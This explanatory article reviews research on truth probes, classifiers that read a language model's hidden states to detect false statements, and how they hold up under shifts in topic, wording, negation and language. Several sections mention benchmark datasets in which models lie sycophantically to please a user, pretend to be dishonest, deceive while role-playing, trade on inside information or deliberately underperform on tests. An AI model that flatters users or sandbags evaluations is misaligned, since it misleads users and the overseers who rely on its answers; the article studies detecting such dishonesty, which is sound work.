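# Truth probes in language models under distribution shift, and whether wrong answers look like correct recall inside the model

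## What a truth probe is and how its success is measured

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts whether a statement is true or an answer is correct. Researchers built the first ones in 2022 and 2023, mostly to detect hallucinations, which are false sentences that a model produces in the same fluent, confident tone as true ones. A reader who doesn't know the facts can't identify these errors from the text. If the model's computation differs between true and false sentences, a probe could use that difference to flag errors. It would also require little extra computation, since the model computes the activations anyway.

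Truth probes often separate true from false very well on data like their training data but do much worse under distribution shift, when the test data differs from the training data. Some wrong answers also produce activations very close to those of correctly recalled facts. Researchers disagree about what the activations encode, and their disagreement is hard to follow without clear definitions, because studies that all report results for "truth" have used different labels and tests.

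### Hidden states, layers and tokens

A language model cuts the sentence "The city of Paris is in France." into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word and the full stop make one token, there are eight. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Every layer adds to the vector both information that the attention mechanism brings over from earlier tokens and the result of further computation at that position. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports its main results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. In that model, the Paris sentence yields 256 hidden states, or about a million numbers.

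A probe usually reads one of the 256 hidden states. In models of this kind, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "Paris" can't reflect the later word "France". Only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole sentence, which is why many studies read the one at the full stop. The layer is harder to choose. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe can separate true from false statements of simple facts from the early to middle layers onward, but can do so for arithmetic statements such as "37 + 15 = 52" only in much later layers.

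### Linear probes and the difference of means

The most common probe is linear. Write h for the hidden state. The probe has a weight vector w of the same length and a single number b, and it computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The dot product w·h measures how far h lies along the direction of w. The function σ converts the sum w·h + b into a number p between 0 and 1, which can serve as the probability that the statement is true. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives about 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives about 0.12. Training, usually by logistic regression, adjusts w and b so that p is high for the true items in a labelled set and low for the false ones. Because the probe has thousands of weights and often only a few thousand training examples, it can fit noise, so researchers usually penalize large weights.

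The weight vector w is one example of a truth direction: a direction in hidden-state space along which true and false items score differently. There is an even simpler way to get one. Average the hidden states of the true items, average those of the false items, and subtract:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false).

This is the difference-of-means direction, which needs no optimisation. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), fifty labelled examples are enough to compute one.

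Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions, as Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth*. Suppose the sentences also vary in a second feature, such as how common their words are, and the direction for that feature is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression will tilt w away from the truth direction to cancel the interference, which improves classification. The difference of means still points along the truth direction, as long as the true and false sentences have the same mix of common and rare words.

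The simpler method is somewhat less accurate. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared the two across three models and three datasets, using AUROC, a ranking score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The difference of means alone averaged 0.834, and logistic regression with a penalty on large weights averaged 0.952. Correcting the difference-of-means direction for how the hidden states vary within each class closed most of the gap, raising its average to 0.920. When they removed the difference-of-means direction from the hidden states, detection fell to 0.499. This is not very surprising, since a linear probe can barely separate two classes that have the same average.

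### The first probes

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a linear probe without any labels. They took yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and wrote each one out twice, once answered "Yes" (x⁺) and once answered "No" (x⁻). From each group they subtracted the group's average hidden state, so that the probe couldn't simply read off the last word. Then they looked for a probe that made this quantity small:

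[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second keeps the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Over ten datasets the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. It also carried over between quite different tasks, averaging 71.8% when trained on product reviews alone. However, the method finds two groups without determining which is the true one, and Burns and colleagues scored whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

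In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, on labeled data. They wrote 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. At the best layer of each model, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2-7b. For Llama 2, it ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. The same kind of classifier applied to BERT, an older and smaller text model, was only 54% accurate, which suggests that the wording of the sentences didn't give the answers away.

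### Statement truth and answer correctness

Azaria and Mitchell made most of their false sentences by swapping in a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". The model only reads these sentences. The label records statement truth, which is whether a statement given to the model is true.

Other studies label answer correctness, which is whether an answer the model itself produced is right. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, gave models prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and compared each completion with the facts. If the model continues with "Chicago", the answer is wrong, because Obama was born in Honolulu.

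These are different measurements, even when the words and the label are the same. A researcher could give a model the finished sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", or the model could write "Chicago" itself. Swapping facts at random mostly produces falsehoods that the model would never have written, while the model's own errors are completions it rated as likely, which probably makes them harder for a probe to detect. A probe could therefore do very well on swapped facts and badly on the model's own mistakes. Marks and Tegmark explicitly separate the two notions and leave question answering out of their definition of truth.

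Some experiments that appear to test answer correctness are closer to tests of statement truth. In *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds and attached either a correct answer ("Nothing happens") or a false one ("You grow watermelons in your stomach"). They compared the hidden states at the end of the question and at the end of each answer, and found that the correct answer generally changed the state more. This is evidence about how a model processes a wrong answer that someone else wrote, and the same difference may or may not appear when the model itself makes the mistake.

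### AUROC, and why a threshold can fail

Most papers in this literature report AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn positive item scores above a randomly drawn negative one. They use it because, unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on the chosen cutoff between "true" and "false".

Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false statements 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine possible pairs of a true and a false statement, the true one scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe usually scores false statements above true ones. Flipping the sign of its scores reverses the ranking, which turns an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9.

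With a threshold of 0.5, the same probe classifies four of the six statements correctly. Now suppose that every score is half as large on new data, so the true statements score 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2, and the false ones 0.3, 0.15 and 0.1. The order hasn't changed, so the AUROC is still 0.89. But every score is now below 0.5, so with the old threshold the probe classifies every statement as false and is useless as a detector, despite its excellent AUROC.

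Azaria and Mitchell found a milder version of this problem when they tested their probes on 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b, about half of them true. The best layer had an AUROC of 0.76, but its accuracy at the usual threshold of 0.5 was only 64%, because scores on these sentences were high and too many false ones were classified as true. They then used 30% of the sentences to choose a better threshold, about 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. Choosing a threshold this way requires labelled examples of the new kind of sentence, which a deployed detector may not have. For this reason, some recent work reports both measures. *Grounding Probes* (2026), for instance, uses AUROC as its main score and reports a second score at an untuned threshold of 0.5.

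### Transfer tests and refit tests

Researchers can test a probe under distribution shift in two ways, which answer different questions. In a transfer test, they train the probe on one dataset and score it unchanged on another. In a refit test, they train a new probe on the shifted data and score it on held-out items of the same kind.

The transfer test is the one that matters to someone who wants to use an existing probe. A low score shows that the old direction doesn't rank the new items correctly, but it doesn't show why. The new hidden states may lack the information, or they may carry it along another direction. The probe may also have learned something that merely coincided with truth in its training data. Poulis and colleagues found a clear case of this last kind. They trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of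 Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was close to 0, which means the probes almost always scored false negated sentences above true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same data ranked the negated sentences correctly.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built an artificial example in which a model has to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with the ally, the true bit always matches the answer the model should give, so a probe trained on them could be reading either one. Such a probe scored an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival. A probe also trained on labelled rival conversations scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. The hidden states therefore still contained the information, although the prompt states the bit, so the second probe may just read a retained copy.

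The refit test tells us more about the model than about any particular probe. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, argue that transfer failures don't show how generally a model can apply its knowledge, so they train and test new probes on each altered version of their data. A low score on this test is stronger evidence than a transfer failure that the information is missing, because the new probe could have found another direction. Still, the result only covers one type of probe, at the layers and token the researchers tried, with the number of examples they had. A high score shows that the information is readable, but not that it lies along the old direction or that the model uses it.

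Retraining a probe can also mislead if the new training data are as ambiguous as the old. Jayabahu gave one model 14 different system prompts and trained a new probe for each, again on ally conversations only. On rival conversations, the new probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same conversations. This suggests that much of the variation across prompts came from retraining the probe.

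### The kinds of shift

"New data" can mean several things, and a probe that copes with one kind of shift may fail on another.

| Shift | From | To | Studied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Cities, companies and other topics | Chemical elements | Azaria and Mitchell |
| Sentence form | Affirmative statements | Negated statements | Poulis and colleagues |
| Wording | Ordinary sentences | The same sentences with typos or unusual word order | Haller and colleagues |
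| Task | Judging product reviews | Completing stories | Burns and colleagues |
| Language | English | French and Spanish | Haller and colleagues |
| Mix of errors | Mostly wrong answers about little-known subjects | More wrong answers about well-known subjects | Cheang and colleagues |

The mix of errors is the least obvious of these, because it can change while the questions look the same. Cheang and colleagues divided wrong answers by how strongly they depended on what the model had learned about the subject. Detection methods on a LLaMA model reached AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93 when the dependence was weak, but only about 0.48 to 0.69 when it was strong.

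For a fixed probe and a fixed set of correct answers, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind of error, weighted by how common that kind is. In Cheang and colleagues' data, 16% of the LLaMA model's errors were of the hard kind. With that mix, a probe that scores 0.90 on the easy errors and 0.60 on the hard ones would score 0.85 overall. If half the errors were hard, the same probe on the same model would score 0.75. A user can therefore learn rather little from a single benchmark AUROC unless the benchmark's errors resemble the ones the user will meet.

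### Three views of what the activations encode

Marks and Tegmark argue that sufficiently large models represent the truth of factual statements along a direction that holds across topics and sentence forms. Haller and colleagues argue that the separation between true and false statements weakens as their wording becomes less like the text the model saw in training. Cheang and colleagues argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned about the subject, so a wrong answer that draws on a strong association produces hidden states much like those of a correct one.

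## The view that models hold a general truth direction

If a large language model represents truth along roughly the same direction whatever a statement is about, a probe trained on statements about cities should also work on statements about Spanish vocabulary. Moving a hidden state along that direction should also change how the model classifies the statement. Supporters of this view accept that some probes will miss the direction, because other features can coincide with truth in a narrow dataset and the probe will pick them up too. They expect transfer to improve as models get larger and training data more varied.

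### Transfer between simple facts

Marks and Tegmark built their main datasets from simple, uncontroversial statements that their models (LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) could very likely judge correctly. Otherwise a probe might fail just because the model didn't know the facts. Each dataset follows one template, such as placing a city in a country, translating a Spanish word, or comparing two numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). Other datasets contain negated versions of the city and translation statements, or pairs of city statements joined with "and" or "or".

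To decide which hidden states to read, Marks and Tegmark asked the 13B model whether the claim that Chicago is in Canada is true. They then replaced its hidden states, one at a time, with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Replacements affected the answer at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that the hidden states at the end of the statement store whether it is true, and they trained their probes there.

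In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations, with any of three training methods. This is probably the paper's best evidence, because statements about number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary have very little in common apart from being true or false. In the 7B model, number comparisons instead clustered by surface features such as the presence of the word "eighty". In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements each separated into true and false, but along opposite directions. In the 70B model, they separated along a common direction. Adding negated city statements to the training data also helped, mostly on other negated sentences, where probes are known to do poorly. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) attribute this weakness to truth occupying two dimensions instead of one.

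### Truth and likely text

Language models learn to predict text, so a supposed truth direction might only reflect how probable a sentence is. True sentences are usually more probable than false ones. For the Spanish translations, the correlation between a sentence's truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns it is 0.95.

This link does not hold for negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates "France" as the most probable country, although "France" makes the sentence false. For negated statements about translations, the correlation between probability and truth is −0.89, so a probe that reads probability should get most of them wrong.

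Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to distinguish likely from unlikely text. They took 10,000 pieces of text that state no facts and ended each with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The probe was accurate on ordinary Spanish translations but did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability conflict. Probability alone therefore can't explain how well the truth probes transfer. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge other possible explanations, including that the direction represents what people commonly believe, since all their statements are uncontroversial.

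### Changing the model's verdict

A probe can read information that the model never uses. To check for this, Marks and Tegmark gave the models Spanish translations and asked whether each was true or false. For false statements, they added the truth direction to the hidden states at the end of the statement, scaled so that it would move the average false statement in the training data to the average true one. They measured the effect as

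(D* − D₋) / (D₊ − D₋).

Here each D is an average gap between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE". D₋ is the gap for false statements and D₊ the gap for true statements, both without intervention, and D* is the gap for false statements after the intervention. The result is 0 if the intervention leaves the gap for false statements unchanged, and 1 if it makes the model call false statements true as confidently as it does true statements.

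The difference-of-means direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85 in the 13B model and 0.81 in the 70B model. Subtracting this direction from true statements, to make the models call them false, scored 0.97 and 0.95. So a direction found with sentences about cities changes the models' verdicts about Spanish words. Directions from logistic regression had much less effect in the 13B model (0.33 and 0.52), even though they classified the statements about equally well.

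However, the direction that Marks and Tegmark trained on likely and unlikely text also worked fairly well, scoring 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model. They suggest that this is because truth and probability nearly coincide in the Spanish translations. If so, the interventions are weaker evidence than the transfer tests that the direction represents truth rather than probability. Repeating the interventions on negated statements would have been more informative.

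### More varied training data

The datasets in these experiments are still quite alike, since all consist of short factual sentences. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, looked for a direction that works across much more varied tasks. They first trained probes on TruthfulQA alone, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A logistic-regression probe on LLaMA-2-7B-chat was 82% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA items but only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63%.

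They then assembled 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, trained on 41 and tested on the same eight as before. Those eight covered three tasks absent from the training data: answering questions from memory, summarisation and sentence completion. Accuracy rose to 69% for logistic regression and 70% for the difference of means, against 65% for asking the model. The variety of datasets mattered far more than the number of examples in each, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. On Mistral-7B, the difference of means reached 77% and logistic regression 72%, against 64% for the better of the two methods without a probe, which uses the probability the model assigns to an answer. On LLaMA-2-13B-chat, the difference of means reached 74%, but asking the model already gave 73%.

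The general view predicts this improvement, though 70% is far below the near-perfect transfer between simple facts. Part of the improvement may also come from something other than truth. For datasets such as TriviaQA, which supply only correct answers, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write convincing false ones. If GPT-4's answers differ in style from the originals, a probe could learn that difference in training and use it again at test time. Their probes also combine the outputs of several attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention mechanism, so the direction they found lies in a space assembled from different parts of the model. Probes that read the residual stream were at least three points less accurate.

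### Why predicting text might produce a truth direction

Language models are trained only to predict the next token, so it isn't obvious why they would represent truth at all. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that claims the moon landing was a hoax is more likely to go on to claim that the earth is flat, so a model that recognises the first claim as false can better predict the second.

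They looked for this clustering in 2,913 news articles with labels for whether each event happened. Two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict (0.09% of pairs against 0.044%). This support is rather indirect, because an article can accurately report that an event didn't happen, in which case the event is labelled false but the claim is true.

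Their toy model shows how the incentive could work. Each training example contains a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are many possible attributes, knowing which case applies saves, on average,

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

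bits when predicting the second attribute. The saving is a full bit when half the examples are true, and only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The model they analysed has a single layer, and it detects falsehood by comparing the sentence with what it has memorised. Write g(x) for the correct attribute of subject x, and g⁻¹(y) for the subject to which attribute y really belongs. After the model has read x and y, its hidden state contains the sum

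−α₁e(x) + α₂e(g⁻¹(y)) + β₁u(g(x)) − β₂u(y),

where e and u are vectors for subjects and attributes, all at right angles to one another, and the four coefficients are positive. In a true sentence, y is g(x) and x is g⁻¹(y), so the terms cancel in pairs. If all four coefficients equal 1, the sum is zero for a true sentence and has length 2 for a false one.

A linear probe can use this difference in length only after the next step, normalisation, which rescales the whole hidden state to a fixed length. Some components of the hidden state, such as one that marks the token's position, don't depend on truth before this step. The comparison leaves less behind in a true sentence, so rescaling makes these other components larger than in a false one, and a linear probe can read their size. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that without normalisation no linear probe could separate true from false in this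 model. The rescaling also makes the model's next prediction more confident after a true sentence, which is how the signal reduces the training loss.

When all the parts of a similar model were trained on data with 99% true examples, it memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. The truth direction appeared abruptly after around 7,500 batches. Small transformers trained on English sentences went through the same two phases.

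Larger models show some of the same behaviour. In Llama-3-8B, the correct final word of a statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones, and adding the truth direction to the hidden states tended to raise its probability again. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe for whether the preceding sentences were true improved from an AUROC of 0.47 at training step 1,000 to 0.83 at the end of training. But Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation produces the signal in Pythia, and they present their mechanism as one possibility among several.

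The explanation does not establish the general view, for two reasons. Each training experiment used a single kind of fact, such as where a person works, so the experiments show how a direction could arise for one relation but not why different relations would share it. Also, "true" in the toy model means matching the attribute most often paired with the subject in the training data, so a falsehood repeated often enough would count as true.

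Other work on training gives a similar reason for caution, since the small models it tested favoured the truth only when the errors in their training data were unsystematic. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained these models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model assigned the correct solution 59% of the combined probability of that solution and all possible errors. Reproducing the training frequencies would give 50%. When the errors in the main experiments followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution never got more than 49%.

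*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test that separates what is true from what sounds true. The examples in the prompt are obviously true or false, while the test claims are surprising truths or common misconceptions. Over the course of training, the model's answers switch back and forth between following truth and following plausibility, rather than improving steadily. Neither study trained probes, so a truth direction could still exist in such models, but training on text apparently doesn't guarantee that a model's answers will favor true claims over merely consistent or plausible ones.

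### From one direction to a spectrum

The current form of the view replaces the single truth direction with many. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a model contains some truth directions that work for almost every kind of truth, some for several kinds, and some for only one.

The experiments covered five types of truth, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Definitional statements include "A triangle has three sides", and empirical ones include "Water boils at 100°C at sea level". Logical statements concern valid inference, fictional ones describe invented worlds, and ethical ones concern whether an action is wrong. Probes scored AUROCs above 0.95 within each type and transferred well between types. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones.

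Probes trained on the five truth types almost entirely failed on two further datasets, however, with AUROCs of about 0.55. For the sycophantic lying dataset, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They counted a response as a lie when the model dropped its original answer for the user's. In the expectation-inverted dataset, the model is prompted to pretend to be dishonest, so false statements comply with the request and true ones count as lies.

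The labels make both failures harder to interpret. A model that changes its answer after reading that a physics professor disagrees may have been responding to evidence, which isn't clearly lying. On the expectation-inverted data, the labels are reversed, so a probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would score close to 0. A score near 0.5 therefore suggests that the old direction hardly separates true from false statements when the model is playing a liar. A probe trained on the inverted data scored about 0.28 on the five truth types. This is below chance, as expected if the probe partly tracked literal truth with the sign flipped.

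Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the datasets together, including three older benchmarks in which models deceive while role-playing, trading on inside information or deliberately underperforming on a test. This probe did about as well on each dataset as the best probe for that dataset. They conclude that general directions exist, even though probes trained on a single domain often fail to find them.

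They also found that sycophancy is closer to other kinds of falsehood in base models, which have only learned to predict text, than in chat models, which were trained further to act as assistants. Probes trained on the non-ethical types scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the 70B model but 0.62 in the chat version. Later training can apparently move some kinds of falsehood away from any general direction a model learns from text.

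### Why the Mahalanobis cosine predicts transfer

If two probes read the same direction, their weight vectors should be similar. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found little similarity between classifiers trained on different tasks and concluded that models represent truth differently in each task.

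Ying and colleagues reply that the ordinary cosine is a poor measure here. Hidden states in their 70B model have 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all the variation in their data lies along fewer than 100 directions. A probe's weights along the remaining directions barely affect its scores, yet the ordinary cosine counts them fully. They use the Mahalanobis cosine instead:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B)),

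where w_A and w_B are the two weight vectors and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the hidden states vary along each direction and how these variations go together. In words, it is a cosine that weights each direction by how much the data vary along it. It also equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

For example, two probes in two dimensions with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look almost opposite. If the data have a variance of 1 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second, with no correlation, the Mahalanobis cosine is (1 − 0.09) / (1 + 0.09), or about 0.83, because the two probes give similar scores on these data.

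For every pair of datasets, Ying and colleagues compared the probes trained on each and tested how well the first probe transferred to the second dataset. In a linear fit, the Mahalanobis cosine between the probes predicted the transfer AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was close to zero for most pairs, including some with almost perfect transfer.

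Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, later worked out why the fit is so good. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores on true and false items, divided by the spread of scores within each class. If the two classes are equally common and the scores within each follow a bell curve, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2) and cos_Σ ≈ s / √(4 + s²),

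where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second formula compares the probe with the best possible linear probe for the test data and assumes that this probe separates the classes very well. Both quantities rise with s and level off at a similar rate, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. When s is 0, 1 and 2, the cosine is 0, 0.45 and 0.71, and the AUROC is 0.50, 0.76 and 0.92.

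They found R² values above 0.93 across three models and 24 datasets, some of which had nothing to do with truth. This makes the rule a general fact about linear probes, so it can't show by itself that a model has a general truth direction. It does undermine the inference that a low ordinary cosine means separate representations of truth. But Azizian and colleagues also directly observed transfer failures that mixing probes and tasks didn't fix. The two groups may have measured different things, since Azizian and colleagues studied activations from which a model produces correct or mistaken answers, while the five truth types consist of statements the model didn't write.

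### Erasing shared and specific directions

To show that general and specific directions coexist, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their domains, removed its direction from every hidden state, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. This gave five general directions at right angles to one another. The first was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain, and the later ones also did well across domains. Even where general directions exist, the phrase "the general truth direction" is therefore misleading, because there can be several.

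They next removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, and finally trained probes on single domains. Most of the remaining directions were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others. In a separate experiment, they erased all the information that a linear probe could use to recognise one type of truth, then retrained probes on the other types. The new probes still worked on their own type but transferred to only some of the others. This suggests that different types of truth share overlapping sets of directions.

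### Unlabelled domains and steering

The joint probe was trained on labelled examples from every domain on which it was tested. A direction found this way may fail in a domain without labelled examples, and it need not correspond to anything the domains share. For example, if factual errors and sycophantic lies had separate directions, the sum of the two would detect both, provided that neither feature varied much in the other's data. That sum would not detect a third kind of falsehood.

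A fairer test leaves whole domains out of the training data. On this test, the evidence for generality is very good among the five types of simple statement, moderate in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and poor for sycophancy. The Mahalanobis cosine doesn't solve the problem either, because computing it requires a probe trained on labelled data from the new domain, and anyone with those labels could test the old probe directly. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest that unsupervised methods, such as Burns and colleagues' method, might eventually remove the need for labels. For now, Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most diverse data possible, but warn that "coverage is never guaranteed".

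Steering raises a second difficulty. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the difference in log probability between the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type. Domain-specific directions increased the difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93. Still, if the model used the general direction to keep its answers truthful, adding that direction shouldn't lower the odds of the correct answer.

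Ying and colleagues reply that the general direction mixes variation related to facts with variation related to sycophancy, while the test only concerned facts. They also suggest that it may be a sum of specific directions, and that only the specific ones influence what the model writes, in which case it could be useful for monitoring but not for steering. This is a reasonable answer, but a sum that a probe happens to find is much less than the abstract representation of truth that Marks and Tegmark proposed. Marks and Tegmark's interventions did change the model's behaviour, but on a task where the model judged a statement already in the prompt, whereas Ying and colleagues measured which answer the model would give. A direction could affect how a model judges a statement it reads without affecting which answer it produces.

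## The view that truth signals depend on familiar wording

The experiments behind the general view mostly used short, correctly spelled English sentences, and a language model's training data probably contains some version of "Paris is in France" thousands of times. The difference between the model's hidden states for true and false statements could therefore depend on familiar wording rather than on the facts expressed. If so, the difference should shrink as the wording becomes less like the training text, even if the meaning stays the same and researchers train a new probe on the reworded sentences.

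Haller and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Zurich, tested this prediction in October 2025. Trivial changes to a prompt can change a model's benchmark score. This could be because the model applies solid knowledge unreliably, or because the knowledge itself is fragile. They examined hidden states to find out which.

### Five ways to rewrite a statement

They used four datasets. True-False, by Azaria and Mitchell, contains simple sentences on six topics. The other three contain questions: TruthfulQA; OpenBookQA, which often requires some reasoning; and MMLU, which covers school, university and professional subjects. They joined each question to one of its candidate answers and labelled the pair by whether the answer was right. The models didn't write these answers, so the labels record only whether each statement is true.

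They then rewrote every dataset in five ways. The examples below are illustrations. The last two columns show results for one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the True-False dataset with a non-linear probe.

| Alteration | Example | Perplexity | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | The city of Pariz is im France. | Rises | Falls as perplexity rises |
| Punctuation noise | The city o,f Paris is; in France. | Rises | Falls as perplexity rises |
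| "Yoda" word order | In France, the city of Paris is. | Rises | Falls as perplexity rises |
| Machine translation | La ville de Paris est en France. | No measurable rise | Falls more sharply |
| Negation | The city of Paris is not in France. | No change | No change |

Typos and punctuation noise each came in five strengths. Typos ranged from one to five random character edits per statement, and punctuation noise ranged from one stray mark every 25 characters to one every five. The translation model NLLB-200 produced French and Spanish versions. Negating a statement reverses its truth, so its label also changes.

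The ten models came from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 1 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the three detection methods, a linear probe and a non-linear probe (a small neural network), use the hidden state at the statement's last token. The third method, P(True), uses only the model's output. Its prompt contains six worked examples followed by a new statement for the model to label as (A) correct or (B) incorrect, and the score is P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)).

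Haller and colleagues trained and tested a new probe on each altered dataset, more than 2,000 probes in all. Because this is a refit test, they attribute drops in separability to the model's representation.

Two of their choices weaken this inference somewhat. They tried six layers, picked the best one on the original data, and used only that layer for the altered data. Poulis and colleagues found that the layer at which truth becomes readable depends on the kind of statement, so the information may have survived at a layer that wasn't tested on the altered data. The second choice was to split the data at random, whereas Azaria and Mitchell tested on a topic the probe had never seen. A random split lets a probe learn cues that only work within a topic, and typos could disrupt those cues without affecting any more general truth signal.

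### Perplexity as a measure of unfamiliarity

To put the different alterations on one scale, Haller and colleagues needed a measure of how unlike the training data a statement is. Most developers don't publish their training data, so they used perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text. For a sequence of N tokens u₁, …, u_N,

PPL = exp{ −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) }.

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. The perplexity would be the same if the model gave each token a probability of 1/4. If a typo cuts the third probability from 1/8 to 1/2048 and leaves the others unchanged, perplexity rises to 16.

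They checked perplexity as a measure of familiarity on OLMo, whose training data is public. For each run of six consecutive tokens in a statement, they counted how often the run occurs in the data, then averaged the counts and took the logarithm. Across about a dozen versions of True-False, this score had a correlation of −0.69 with perplexity, so versions with low perplexity tended to contain more common sequences. When they replaced perplexity with the counts, separability still fell as the text became less familiar. These results reasonably support perplexity as a rough measure, although a dozen points is not many, and several of them differ only in the amount of the same noise.

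### The decline in separability

On the original True-False sentences, all three methods reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but they did worse as perplexity rose. The non-linear probe's AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 on the four original datasets, and it declined on all four.

Most of the other models showed the same pattern, but the two Gemma models barely did. On True-False, a line fitted to AUROC and perplexity had a slope of −0.07 for the 4B Gemma model, compared with −0.43 for Llama-3.1-8B. On MMLU, the slopes for both Gemma models were slightly positive, with standard errors at least as large as the slopes. Haller and colleagues conclude that separability declines regardless of the model, but this claim is too strong for the Gemma models.

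A model might fail on reworded facts because it barely knew them. One test used only the MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in the usual multiple-choice format. Separability was higher on these questions, but it declined at least as steeply: the slope for the non-linear probe was −0.67, against −0.53 for all questions, and for P(True) it was −0.67 against −0.59. Weak knowledge therefore probably doesn't explain the decline. The control is imperfect because a model can get some four-option questions right by luck. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that models store factual knowledge in partly task-specific parameters, so answering a question and classifying a statement may also rely on different parts of the model.

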